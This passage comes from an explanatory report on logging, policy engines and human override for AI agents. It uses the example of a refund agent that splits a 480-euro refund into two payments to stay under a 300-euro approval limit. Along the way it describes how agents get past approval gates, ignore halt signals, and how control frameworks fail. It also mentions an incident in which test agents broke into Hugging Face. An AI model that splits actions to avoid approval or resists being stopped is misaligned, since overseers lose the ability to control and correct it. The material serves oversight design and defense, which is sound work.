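A rule can also be undecidable when the field appears in only some of the relevant records. Suppose the first payment span has an order number and the second does not. The proposition doesn't apply, because it only covers cases where every relevant record lacks the field. But the auditor still can't connect the payments, so the shop needs to record the order number on every payment.

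Nian and colleagues measure this as the share of an organisation's rules that can be decided from the log. If four of the shop's ten rules depend on the order number, a log without it can score at most 0.6. An organisation with no rules scores 1 by definition, so the score means little without the list of rules. The shop can apply this by writing its rules first, listing the fields each one requires, and only then deciding what to record. Later analysis may still recover a missing order number from a surviving message, but it can't recover a field that left no trace.

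### Formats built for other purposes

Security teams also need to combine records from many products. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) sorts events into classes, such as logins, file changes and calls to a service, and lists the required, recommended and optional fields for each class. A record of a call to the payment service would identify the account that made it and where it came from. It could also show whether a security control had allowed or blocked the call, which would help an auditor look for an earlier, refused attempt to pay 480 euros. But if every refund goes through the agent's account, the account name won't show which customer or employee made the request. OCSF has a field for source data that fits nowhere else, and the order number might well be stored there.

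Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI for testing models, produces a log for each evaluation. For every test case, the log holds the input, the messages, the score and an ordered transcript of events, such as model calls, tool calls and decisions to approve or reject a tool call. Researchers can keep full messages because test cases rarely contain real customers' data. The shop can't tell from its live records whether the old version of the model would also have split the refund. To investigate, it could use Inspect to give both versions the same test case many times and compare the transcripts. The results would show how each version tends to act, but they would be weaker evidence of what happened on the day.

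Research agents raise a different problem, because an auditor often wants to check a sentence in a finished paper. In *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose a format whose basic unit is the artefact, such as a draft, table, sample or single claim. Each artefact gets a stable identifier and a hash, a short code computed from its content. Other records show which earlier artefacts it came from, who or what evaluated it, and where a person stepped in.

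In their main example, an agent writes that a new method improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, while the experiment log shows a smaller gain or none. The trace would record the following steps:

1. The experiment log and the draft each become an artefact.
2. A program extracts the claim from the draft and records the draft as its parent.
3. The claim becomes an artefact too, with a link to the exact row and value in the experiment log that should support it.
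4. A checker compares the two numbers and attaches the result "unsupported", along with both values.

The format records where a claim came from separately from what supports it, because a sentence may come from a draft without any support in the data. A parent identifier alone can't make this distinction. With both recorded, a reviewer can search for all unsupported claims instead of reading hundreds of model calls. If someone later corrects a claim, the old version and its failed check stay in the log.

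Yin and colleagues don't want to replace OpenTelemetry, and their records can point to spans for the details of how a step ran. They concede that full adoption may not be feasible soon, and suggest five minimum requirements, including keeping approvals, pauses and rejected candidates in the log. Step 2 looks like the weak point because if the program misses a claim, nobody will check it and the log won't show the omission.

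| Format | Basic unit | What it could add in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry conventions | A timed step | The order and timing of the model calls and payments |
| OCSF | A security event | The account that called the payment service, and any blocked attempt |
| Inspect log | A test case | How often each model version splits a refund under test |
| Format proposed by Yin and colleagues | An artefact or claim | A check of the agent's statement that it had followed the limit |

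The formats overlap little, so an organization might use several and connect their records with a shared identifier. None of them specifies which records the law requires. The ISO/IEC 24970 standard on AI system logging is more relevant to that question.

### What a common format brings, and what it costs

A common format lets an auditor use tools that the audited company didn't choose. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic had begun a public beta that exports traces of its hosted agents in OpenTelemetry's format. A customer can send the traces to the monitoring tools it already uses and keep them alongside its own records. Groves adds that private field names tie a company to one monitoring supplier, because changing suppliers means rewriting the recording code. Common names also make it easier to compare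 agents from different makers.

Developers can use OpenTelemetry's Weaver tool to test whether their records follow the format. It compares the attributes that a program emits with the published list. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that writes the recording code for a framework and checks the output with Weaver, while engineers review the plan and the resulting code. Such checks can catch a wrong name but not the absence of the order number that the shop needed, because the conventions don't require one.

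The conventions have also changed often. Greptime (2026), a database company, says the work began with a group that OpenTelemetry formed in April 2024 to cover model calls, and that the group later took on agents, MCP calls and evaluation. According to Groves, the mid-2024 versions did not cover tools or agents, and version 1.37 in 2025 was the first that could describe a modern agent well. The field for the model's provider also changed from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name".

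To avoid breaking existing dashboards, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* says older recording libraries should keep their old field names by default and use the new ones only if a developer sets an option. As a result, two copies of the same library can produce different fields. An auditor who searches only for the new name will miss every record that uses the old one, with no warning.

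Suppliers also vary in how they apply the conventions. Groves sorted 13 tools by how closely they followed them in May 2026 and put only five in the top group. Two tools in the bottom group replaced the standard names with private ones. Another tool used the right names but stored every number as text. Another attached tool calls to the parent span as attributes instead of giving each its own span, so a program that counts tool-call spans would find no payments. The ranking is one engineer's opinion, and his employer sells a competing product, but the faults he lists are specific enough for others to check. Groves also warns that a mismatched name can make a dashboard show zero without any error message.

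A shared format can also standardise only what very different systems have in common. Greptime notes that tool-call parameters have a different structure every time, so the conventions allow any kind of value in the arguments field. They establish where to find the arguments of a refund, but someone who knows the tool has to explain whether "240" means euros or cents and whether it includes tax.

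Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. If the shop keeps one trace in ten at random, a refund split into two payments within a single trace has a 10% chance of being kept. If the two payments are in separate traces and the shop samples each independently, the chance of keeping both is 1%.

A sampler that decides at the start of a step has little information. For tool calls, the conventions list only the operation name as something that should be available at that point, so the sampler could keep all tool calls but couldn't reliably select them by amount. Some systems wait until the trace is complete, then keep those with errors or long delays. The split refund had neither, so those criteria wouldn't have selected it. For an audit, the shop would do better to keep every run that moves money, which should be practical if payments are a small part of its traffic.

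Even without sampling, an absence of spans doesn't prove that nothing happened. OpenTelemetry (2026) pointed out in November that an empty dashboard can also mean that the system stopped reporting. If the shop has no payment spans for an afternoon, it can check the payment service's own list of transactions.

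## Machine-readable policies and how they are checked

The shop can use the order numbers in its log to discover days later that its agent paid out 480 euros without approval, but it would rather refuse the second payment before any money moves. It can write the limit as a machine-readable policy, which is a rule in a formal language, and have a policy engine check each payment. A policy engine is software that checks a proposed action against a set of written rules and returns a decision. If the shop keeps the rules and the inputs, an auditor can rerun the check later.

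### Separating the decision from its enforcement

Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, point out that if developers write permission checks into an application, an auditor has to read its code to learn who may do what. Developers can instead keep the rules separate from the program. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a standard for access rules, divides access control among four components.

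| Component | Task | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Policy enforcement point | Requests a decision and carries it out | The gateway in front of the refund server |
| Policy decision point | Evaluates the rules | The policy engine |
| Policy information point | Supplies facts that the rules need | The shop's payment ledger |
| Policy administration point | Creates the rules | The tool in which the finance team sets the limit |

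The decision point can return "permit", "deny", "not applicable" (no rule covers the request) or "indeterminate" (the engine could not reach an answer). The enforcement point must still allow or block the request in the last two cases. XACML calls an enforcement point "deny-biased" if it allows a request only when the decision is "permit", which is the sensible choice for payments.

This division lets an organization use one set of rules for many tools. But the engine can't block a call by itself, and the rules never run for a call that bypasses the gateway.

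### Two refund rules in Rego

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine with its own rule language, Rego. According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, rules can draw on a document called `input`, which describes the request, and on stored facts called `data`. A limit on each payment could look like this:

```
package refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tool == "refund_payment"
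    input.amount_eur <= 300
}
```

Both conditions must hold for `allow` to be true. The `default` line makes the result false when either fails. Without that line, the result would be undefined, and the gateway would have to interpret it.

A cumulative limit for each order needs one more fact, the amount already refunded:

```
allow if {
    input.tool == "refund_payment"
    input.amount_eur + input.refunded_eur <= 300
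}
```

| Payment | Amount | Already refunded | Limit per payment | Cumulative limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 240 | 0 | 240: allowed | 240: allowed |
| Second | 240 | 240 | 240: allowed | 480: refused |

The engine does not update `refunded_eur`, so the gateway has to get it from the ledger. Alternatively, the shop could give OPA a list of earlier payments and have the rule add up the ones for the same order.

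In either case, the result depends on how quickly the ledger updates. The two payments in the earlier trace began 2.6 seconds apart. If the ledger took three seconds to register the first, the second request would arrive with a total of zero and pass. To prevent this, the shop has to reserve each amount in the ledger before it lets the next payment through.

The cumulative rule also leaves the customer with half a refund. The shop may prefer to mark the second payment as pending until a person decides.

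### When rules conflict or an input is missing

If the shop adds the cumulative rule but forgets to delete the old one, the second payment still goes through. OPA treats rules with the same name as alternatives, so `allow` is true if either rule is satisfied. An auditor who found the cumulative limit in the rule file could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had been enforced.

XACML resolves conflicts between rules with a combining algorithm, which the policy's author selects. In OASIS's 2024 draft of version 4.0, a single denial decides the result under "deny-overrides", and a single permission does under "permit-overrides". Under "first-applicable", the first rule that applies to the request decides the result. The same two refund rules can therefore give opposite decisions under different algorithms, so an auditor needs to know the algorithm as well as the rules.

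Cedar, an open-source language that Amazon Web Services uses in its own products, allows only one way to combine rules. Each policy begins with "permit" or "forbid". The engine allows a request if at least one "permit" policy matches and no "forbid" policy does. In Cedar, the shop could write:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
        action == Action::"RefundPayment", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"RefundPayment", resource)
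unless { context.amount_eur + context.refunded_eur <= 300 };
```

The principal is whoever acts, the resource is what they act on (here, the order), and the context holds other facts about the request. Adding another "permit" policy cannot cancel this limit, and the order of the policies makes no difference.

The rule can still allow a payment it should block. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the engine ignores any policy that causes an error. If a request arrives without `refunded_eur`, the "forbid" policy fails and the "permit" policy lets the payment through. Rego has a similar problem because an expression that refers to a missing value is undefined, so a `deny` rule that needed the total would not fire. The `allow` rules above are safer because a missing value leaves the result at false.

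In Cedar, the shop can close the gap by adding `context has refunded_eur &&` at the start of the condition, so that a missing total triggers the prohibition. The engine also reports which policies caused errors, so the gateway could refuse any payment for which an error is reported.

### What can be proved about Cedar policies

Cedar comes with a validator that checks policies before use. The shop supplies a schema that lists its types of data and the fields each kind of request may contain. If the schema marks `refunded_eur` as optional, the validator rejects a policy that reads the field without first checking that it exists. The validator's guarantees apply only to requests that match the schema.

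A second tool can compare two sets of policies across every possible request. It works as follows:

1. The tool translates both sets into logical formulas, with the request's fields as unknowns.
2. It adds the condition that one set allows the request and the other does not.
3. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, looks for such a request.
4. If the solver finds one, the tool displays it as a counterexample. If none exists, the two sets agree on every well-formed request.

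Let a be the amount of a payment and r the amount already refunded. To find a payment that the per-payment limit allows and the cumulative limit refuses, the solver needs values for which

a ≤ 300 and a + r > 300

The split refund, with a = 240 and r = 240, is one solution. The comparison would therefore have exposed the weakness before any customer asked for a refund, though the solver might have found different numbers.

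Cutler and colleagues demonstrate this with a to-do list app. The original rules let any user create lists and see which lists they owned, except that interns could not create any. A rewrite that seemed equivalent also stopped interns from seeing their own lists, and the solver found an intern's request that the two versions treated differently. Across the team's example applications, such questions took an average of 75.1 milliseconds to encode and solve.

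Cedar has no general loops and its policies can't change anything while they run, so the solver can in principle always reach an answer. The team used the proof checker Lean to prove basic properties of Cedar, including that a matching "forbid" always overrides a "permit". When the paper appeared, the team had proved the translation into formulas correct only by hand and was working on a Lean proof. The team also ran the working software and the Lean model on the same random inputs, which uncovered nearly two dozen bugs.

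These proofs cover one request at a time, so they can't establish that refunds on an order will never exceed 300 euros. That also depends on the ledger supplying the right total. Someone also has to think of the comparison. If nobody had included `refunded_eur` in the schema, the solver could not have found the problem.

Provability is a better reason to choose Cedar than speed. Cedar was 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego in the team's tests on three example applications, but that hardly matters for an agent that spends seconds waiting for its model. Rego suits rules that calculate something from a list, such as the sum of earlier refunds. With Cedar, the shop has to calculate that sum in other code, which the proofs don't cover.

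### What a decision log has to keep

OPA can record every decision. Using the fields in Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, a shortened entry for the second payment might look like this:

```
{"decision_id": "5b1f08c2",
 "trace_id": "7c1e0a52d94b4f7f8e31b6c05d2a9f14",
 "bundles": {"refunds": {"revision": "r41"}},
 "path": "refunds/allow",
 "input": {"tool": "refund_payment", "order": "A-1093",
           "amount_eur": 240, "refunded_eur": 240},
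 "result": false}
```

The revision identifies the version of the rules in force, and the trace identifier connects the decision to the agent's run. To see why both the revision and the input matter, suppose that the engine allowed both payments and the log contained only the results. At least three explanations would fit:

- The per-payment limit was still in force, so the finance team had not updated the rule.
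- The cumulative limit was in force, but the ledger reported a total of zero.
- Both rules were in force, and the old one allowed the payment.

The revision number would show which of the three sets of rules was used, and the input would reveal a wrong total. An auditor could then run the old rules on the stored input and check the result. This works only if the shop keeps every past version of the rules, because a revision number is useless without the text it refers to.

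The shop should send the running total as part of the input. The log's documented fields include the input but not the facts that OPA stores in `data`, so a total kept there could determine the decision without appearing in the log entry.

Some rules also query outside services, whose answers may change before an auditor repeats the check. OPA can log those answers, but it omits them if the entry would exceed a size limit. Operators can also mask sensitive fields, in which case the entry lists what they removed. They can also filter out whole categories of decisions or set a rate above which OPA discards entries. These last two settings are riskier for an audit, and neither is suitable for payments.

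### Rule systems made for agents

OPA and Cedar check requests of any kind, whether or not an agent made them. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a rule language for agents, which connects to the framework before an action, after its result and at the end of the task. Each rule has a trigger, one or more checks and a response. A refund rule might read:

```
rule @refund_limit
trigger refund_payment
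check order_total_above_300
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The rule's response can stop the agent, ask a person, run a predefined action or have the model reconsider. The check is a Python function that receives the user's request and the steps taken so far, so it could add up earlier payments in the same run. It would not count payments from another run unless it also read the ledger. The rule is easy to read partly because the difficult logic is in that function, so an auditor would have to read the function too.

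The researchers tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent:

- A coding agent received 750 risky instructions and tried to run 422 programs. The rules flagged 333 of them (79%). The paper puts the figure at over 90%, which fits if one leaves out two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw that the test had asked for. The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run.
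- A robot agent had completed up to 79% of hazardous tasks, depending on the category. With the rules, it completed none, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.
- A self-driving system obeyed the law in all eight scenarios, using rules from an earlier project.

Checking the rules took an average of 2.83 milliseconds for the coding agent, which took 25.4 seconds to complete its work, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, which took 9.82 seconds. The speed results are convincing, but the safety results are less so because the team wrote the coding rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, and a business would have no such list of what will go wrong.

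Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 language model write rules from a few examples. Those rules caught 87.26% of risky code in cases the model had not been given, and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the robot, the paper reports 95.56% both as the share of risky cases stopped and as precision, the share of alarms that were correct. These are different quantities, so the figure is hard to interpret.

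Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit places more emphasis on records. The version 1.0 draft of its *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* defines four outcomes: allow, deny, escalate to a person, or allow with a warning. The specification is a set of requirements, not a test, so it doesn't show how well the toolkit stops harmful actions.

The specification has an optional field for the policy version, meant to reveal an unannounced return to weaker rules, and another for a hash of the action's arguments. Each entry also has a hash of its own content, but that hash doesn't cover these two fields, so someone could alter them without invalidating the entry. Microsoft warns about this and plans to fix it in version 1.1. Until then, an organization could put the policy version in the general "data" field, which the hash does cover.

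Recording must also never delay a decision, so when the queue of events is full, by default at 1,024, the software discards the oldest. A busy shop could lose the record of a payment this way. It would be better to refuse a payment than to make it without a record.

### How a rule knows who is acting for whom

The Cedar rule above permits an agent called "refund-agent" to make payments. The engine can't verify that the request came from that agent, or determine which employee or customer the agent was acting for. It needs both facts as trusted inputs.

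Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed identifiers for individual running AI systems in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). An identifier can link an action to a particular agent and to information such as who deployed the agent. South, Marro and colleagues describe signed delegation, a way to show that an agent had permission, in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). Their design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, protocols that many websites already use for logins.

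In the refund case, after an employee logs in, the shop's identity service could issue a credential stating that this employee allows this agent to refund up to 300 euros per order until six in the evening. The service would sign the credential with a private key. When the agent requests a payment, the gateway would check the signature with the matching public key, confirm that the credential has not expired or been revoked, and pass its contents to the policy engine. A rule could then compare the payment with both the employee's limit and the shop's.

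A valid signature shows who issued the permission and that nobody has changed it since. If the employee had authorised refunds of up to 300 euros per payment, the split refund would carry a valid credential. Beheshti, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* that shared protocols such as MCP leave much of this work undone, including defining what an agent may do on someone's behalf.

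Nian and colleagues consider tracing who caused an outcome a largely unsolved problem when agents pass tasks to one another, even with signed delegation. A decision log should therefore store the credential's identifier and every link in the delegation chain.

### Where rules fall short

A rule can test only the fields it receives. The cumulative limit relies on the order number, so if the agent attaches a different number to the second payment, the total starts again at zero and the payment passes. The gateway should therefore check the shop's own database to confirm that the order belongs to the customer and find what it cost. It shouldn't accept a running total from the agent. Even a correct total doesn't show whether the customer returned the goods.

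Rules also miss distinctions that people make easily. In the AgentSpec tests, o1 turned a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, including watering plants. Another of its rules did not treat heating a kettle filled with wine as unsafe. A rule against deleting important configuration files protected only the files named in the examples. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise requirements, which helps, but only with cases that someone has foreseen.

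Each newly discovered case tends to add a rule or an exception. The coding tests needed 25 rules for 25 categories of risk, although one robot rule about pouring prevented 96 of the 250 hazards. More rules create more chances for conflict, as with the two refund limits. Cedar's comparison tool is most useful at this stage because it can show the effect of a change that is too complex for one person to work out, though it can't show whether the shop wanted that effect.

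### Behaviour documents in ordinary language

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, by contrast, are public documents that describe in ordinary language how each company wants its models to behave. The Model Spec ranks instructions by their source, so a developer's instructions generally outrank a user's. Anthropic's constitution mostly explains values and the reasons for them, but it also includes a short list of absolute prohibitions.

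A policy engine can't apply these documents, although anyone can read them. Suppose the shop's instructions tell the agent to get approval for refunds above 300 euros. Most readers would probably agree that splitting a 480-euro refund into payments below the limit to avoid approval defeats the instruction's purpose. But if the customer had asked for separate payments for two articles, readers might well disagree. Another language model could judge the case, but its verdict might change from one run to the next, and an auditor couldn't replay it like a Rego rule.

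The documents also describe what a company is aiming for, which training may not achieve. An auditor can still use them to distinguish behaviour the company intended from behaviour it failed to prevent. They let outsiders object to the company's aims before anything goes wrong, and can cover situations that no rule writer foresaw.

A rule in an engine always gives the same result for the same inputs, and it can block a payment before the money leaves. It is clearly a better tool than a behaviour document for enforcing a limit that the shop can express in euros. But blocking the second payment does not address why the agent tried to split the refund. If the agent was trying to avoid the approval step, it might look for a way around other limits too, and a behaviour document at least gives people a public standard for criticising that.

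## How people approve, stop and reverse actions

A policy engine can refer a payment to a person for a decision instead of refusing it. Override is a person's power to approve, refuse, pause, stop or reverse what a system does, and it takes four forms.

| Form | When it happens | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before an action | An employee decides whether the agent may make a payment |
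| Interruption | During a run | An employee pauses the agent after the first payment |
| Shutdown | At any time | The shop ends the agent's ability to pay anyone |
| Reversal | After an action | The shop tries to get 240 euros back |

### Approval before an action

A typical approval takes five steps:

1. A rule marks a proposed tool call as needing approval.
2. The framework pauses the run and saves its state, including the conversation, the completed steps and the pending call.
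3. A reviewer receives the request.
4. The reviewer approves or refuses it.
5. The framework loads the saved state and continues.

The saved state lets a reviewer answer hours later, even if the server has restarted. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some frameworks also let the reviewer edit the call before approving it.

A request for approval may not pause everything the agent is doing. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks with small fixed programs and no language model, so the results reflect the frameworks alone. Five of the six can ask for approval before an action, and in all five the request paused its own branch of the run but not other actions in the same step. If one branch asks for approval of a whole refund while another starts the payment, the money can be sent before the reviewer decides.

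In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on the LangGraph framework, all 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request ran while the workflow was waiting for approval, and none of the 694 scheduled for later did. It's less clear how often this happens in practice. GPT-4o requested a sensitive action alongside another one in 14% of test runs, but in more natural customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time. An attacker could reliably trigger the fault with hidden instructions.

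Resuming a run in LangGraph can cause a different error, because LangGraph restarts the interrupted step from its beginning. If a single step makes the first payment and then asks for approval of the second, approval repeats the first payment and the customer receives 720 euros. Three other frameworks avoided this because they keep completed work. The shop can also give each payment a fixed identifier, so that the payment service can recognise a repeat and ignore it.

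Khan proposes a gate outside the framework that holds each action until someone decides whether to allow it. The gate also rejects repeats. It blocked every violation found in the tests and added about a millisecond per action, but it works only if every action goes through it.

The shop also has to decide what happens when nobody answers. For refunds, it should probably treat silence as a refusal, because a late refund is easier to correct than a wrong one. The log should record "expired" separately from "refused", since nobody judged the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version of this problem in a coding agent, where a second model checks actions in the user's place. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and asks a person. If the run has no user interface, the software ends the process.

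### What the reviewer has to see

The approval step can also fail when the framework works correctly. The limit applies to each payment separately, so a refund made as two payments of 240 euros triggers no approval request, and no employee hears about it. A manager who reviewed only the approval requests would find nothing wrong.

Now suppose that the shop uses the cumulative limit and sends the second payment to an employee with this prompt:

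```
Refund 240 euros to customer, order A-1093. Approve?
```

The employee knows that refunds below 300 euros are routine, and approves. The rule worked, but the first payment was not in view. A better prompt would be:

```
Rule: a person must approve refunds above 300 euros per order
Order A-1093: customer paid 480 euros
Already refunded: 240 euros at 10:02:14, without approval
This payment: 240 euros
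Total refunded after this payment: 480 euros
```

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much such information helps. They gave each of 80 volunteers one of four interfaces and asked them to judge 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests broke the user's original instructions.

| What the interface showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
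|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of organising them is less certain. After adjustment, the last interface reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface. The split refund has only one link to explain, so a short statement should be enough.

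A summary like this can be wrong. In a separate test, the software that supplied the facts missed 7 of 120 violations and could not reach a verdict on 6 more. A confident but false summary could be worse than none because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Hossain and colleagues therefore link each statement to the events behind it, and call for a study that shows reviewers deliberately wrong summaries.

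Reviewers also need to know whether they can undo the action, which *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing in the prompt.

### What the approval record has to keep

An auditor who finds only the word "approved" can't tell whether the employee saw the first refund prompt or the second. The record needs at least the following:

| Field | What it lets an auditor check |
|---|---|
| Times at which the request appeared and closed | How long the reviewer took, and whether a request never closed |
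| The reviewer's identity and login | Who decided |
| The prompt exactly as displayed | What the reviewer saw |
| Approved, edited, refused or expired | What the reviewer decided, if anything |
| The call as proposed, as approved and as executed | Whether anything changed along the way |
| The rule and its version | Why the request went to a person |
| The identifier of any earlier refused attempt | Whether the agent was trying again |

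The separate opening and closing times follow a suggestion by Nian and colleagues, who propose explicitly marking the start and end of each phase to help auditors tell whether an approval was never given or just not recorded. A request with neither marker would still leave no record.

The identity field is only as reliable as the reviewer's login. Khan leaves it to each organisation to verify that an approval came from the operator. The shop should have reviewers log in with credentials that the agent can't use, because otherwise the agent could approve its own payments.

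An approval should cover only the exact call the reviewer saw. If the agent changes the amount or recipient afterwards, the gateway should require a new approval. It should also rerun the rules just before paying, because another refund may have gone through while the request was waiting.

Suppose an employee refuses a refund of 480 euros and the agent tries again with 240. Unless the gateway links the two requests by order number, the next reviewer and the auditor will both take the second for a new request. When Anthropic's automated check blocks an action, the agent receives an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. A request for half the amount might be such a workaround, and the instruction alone can't prevent it.

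Decision times are useful but easy to overinterpret. An approval after two seconds suggests that the reviewer did not read a five-line prompt, but a reviewer who takes 40 seconds may have spent that time doing something else.

### Interruption during a run

A user can pause an agent, correct it and let it continue, but actions already under way are harder to stop. In the earlier trace, the second payment began at 10:02:16.7 and took half a second. If an employee had pressed "stop" at 10:02:16.8, the screen might have shown "cancelled" while the payment went through.

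Khan found that, in all five Python frameworks tested, when a tool ran on a separate thread, its action took effect after the software had reported the cancellation. Time limits can fail in the same way, so a payment reported as timed out may still have gone through. The log should record when someone requested the stop, when the software confirmed it and what happened to each unfinished call. For a payment, the shop has to get that outcome from the payment service.

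Telling the agent to stop is less reliable. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested whether agents stop when a halt signal reaches them through the service they are using. Gemini detected the signal and stopped, but OpenAI's models rarely detected it. The paper concludes that a stop is reliable only when something outside the agent enforces it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Over the same range of experience, the share of sessions in which users let it act without any approval rose from about 20% to over 40%.

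Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching the run and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but people also have more chances to interrupt an agent that runs for longer. According to a model that classified the interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). The interruption rate therefore mostly measures how often people steer the agent, and is weak evidence of whether they notice dangerous actions.

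### Shutdown, credentials and sub-agents

Closing the agent's window may end very little. The agent may have started sub-agents, which are further agents that work on parts of the task, and these can keep running with their own credentials. Payment requests may also be waiting in a queue. The shop could shut everything down in this order:

1. Block new payments at the gateway.
2. Revoke the credentials of the agent and of every sub-agent.
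3. Stop their processes.
4. Cancel queued requests and find out what happened to unfinished ones.
5. Save the logs and the agent's state before anyone restarts it.

The second step works only if the gateway checks a current list of revoked credentials. Otherwise, a permission that expires at 6 p.m. keeps working until then, even if the shop revokes it at noon.

The order matters because an abrupt stop can cause harm. If the shop kills the agent after it pays a customer but before it records the payment, the ledger will be missing that payment, and the restarted agent may pay again.

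Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that agents are particularly hard to stop because control is divided among many parties. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A capable agent may also resist being stopped, which is a good reason to keep the controls out of its reach.

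Perez had two language models classify reported incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents retained. Where someone could have stopped the harm but didn't, they usually lacked the technical means if it involved an agent or a physical system, and the legal authority if it was a harm such as fraud or deepfakes. The 80% figure doesn't measure how often stops work in general, because a system stopped in time may never appear in a database of harm.

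### Reversing an action

A database can often undo a change before it becomes final. Once other people have received money or information, the shop usually needs a compensating transaction, a new action meant to offset the original. Both actions stay in the record, and the compensating one should include the original's identifier.

In the refund case, the shop might be able to cancel the second payment while it is still pending. Once the payment has gone through, the shop could ask the customer to return 240 euros or, with the customer's agreement, deduct it from a later purchase. Either attempt can fail, and a demand for money may need approval. If the customer was entitled to the full 480 euros, the shop has no reason to reverse anything, but it should record the missed approval and fix the rule.

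Some actions have no useful compensation. The shop can apologise for an email that reveals a customer's address, but it can't make the recipient forget the address. Approval matters most for these actions because the later forms of override come after the harm is done.

Anthropic used a model to classify 998,481 sampled tool calls and estimated that 0.8% of them, about 8,000, were irreversible. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where version control makes many mistakes easy to undo, so the share could be much higher for an agent that sends money or messages.

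### How well people use these powers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that users accept 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. The same article reports a controlled experiment that provides much stronger evidence.

The company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a pattern known as approval fatigue. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

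The testers caught only 6 commands that the automated check missed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943, which suggests that a tired reviewer adds little to the automated check. But the testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, and Anthropic was testing its own product. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the article, Willison (2026) agrees that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

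People did better in a shorter test with plainer prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Three groups used different permission systems:

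- People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones.
- People who received only the prompts that a model considered necessary blocked 53.9%.
- People who set their own rules in advance blocked about 40%.

The third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They received fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, but approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group. All three groups felt similarly in control.

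Not every such approval was a mistake. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which was not part of the task but might be welcome to many travellers. Yan added people to the third group after the initial random assignment, which somewhat weakens the comparison.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear how it would affect the files.

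None of this research isolates automation bias, which would require varying the machine's advice while keeping the underlying evidence the same. The studies show that people approve too much, but not whether they do so because they trust the agent, want to finish their work or have stopped reading.

### Can approval be more than a formality?

These results support the criticism that approval mainly gives a company someone to blame. One response is to ask people for approval less often and choose more carefully which actions need it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do.

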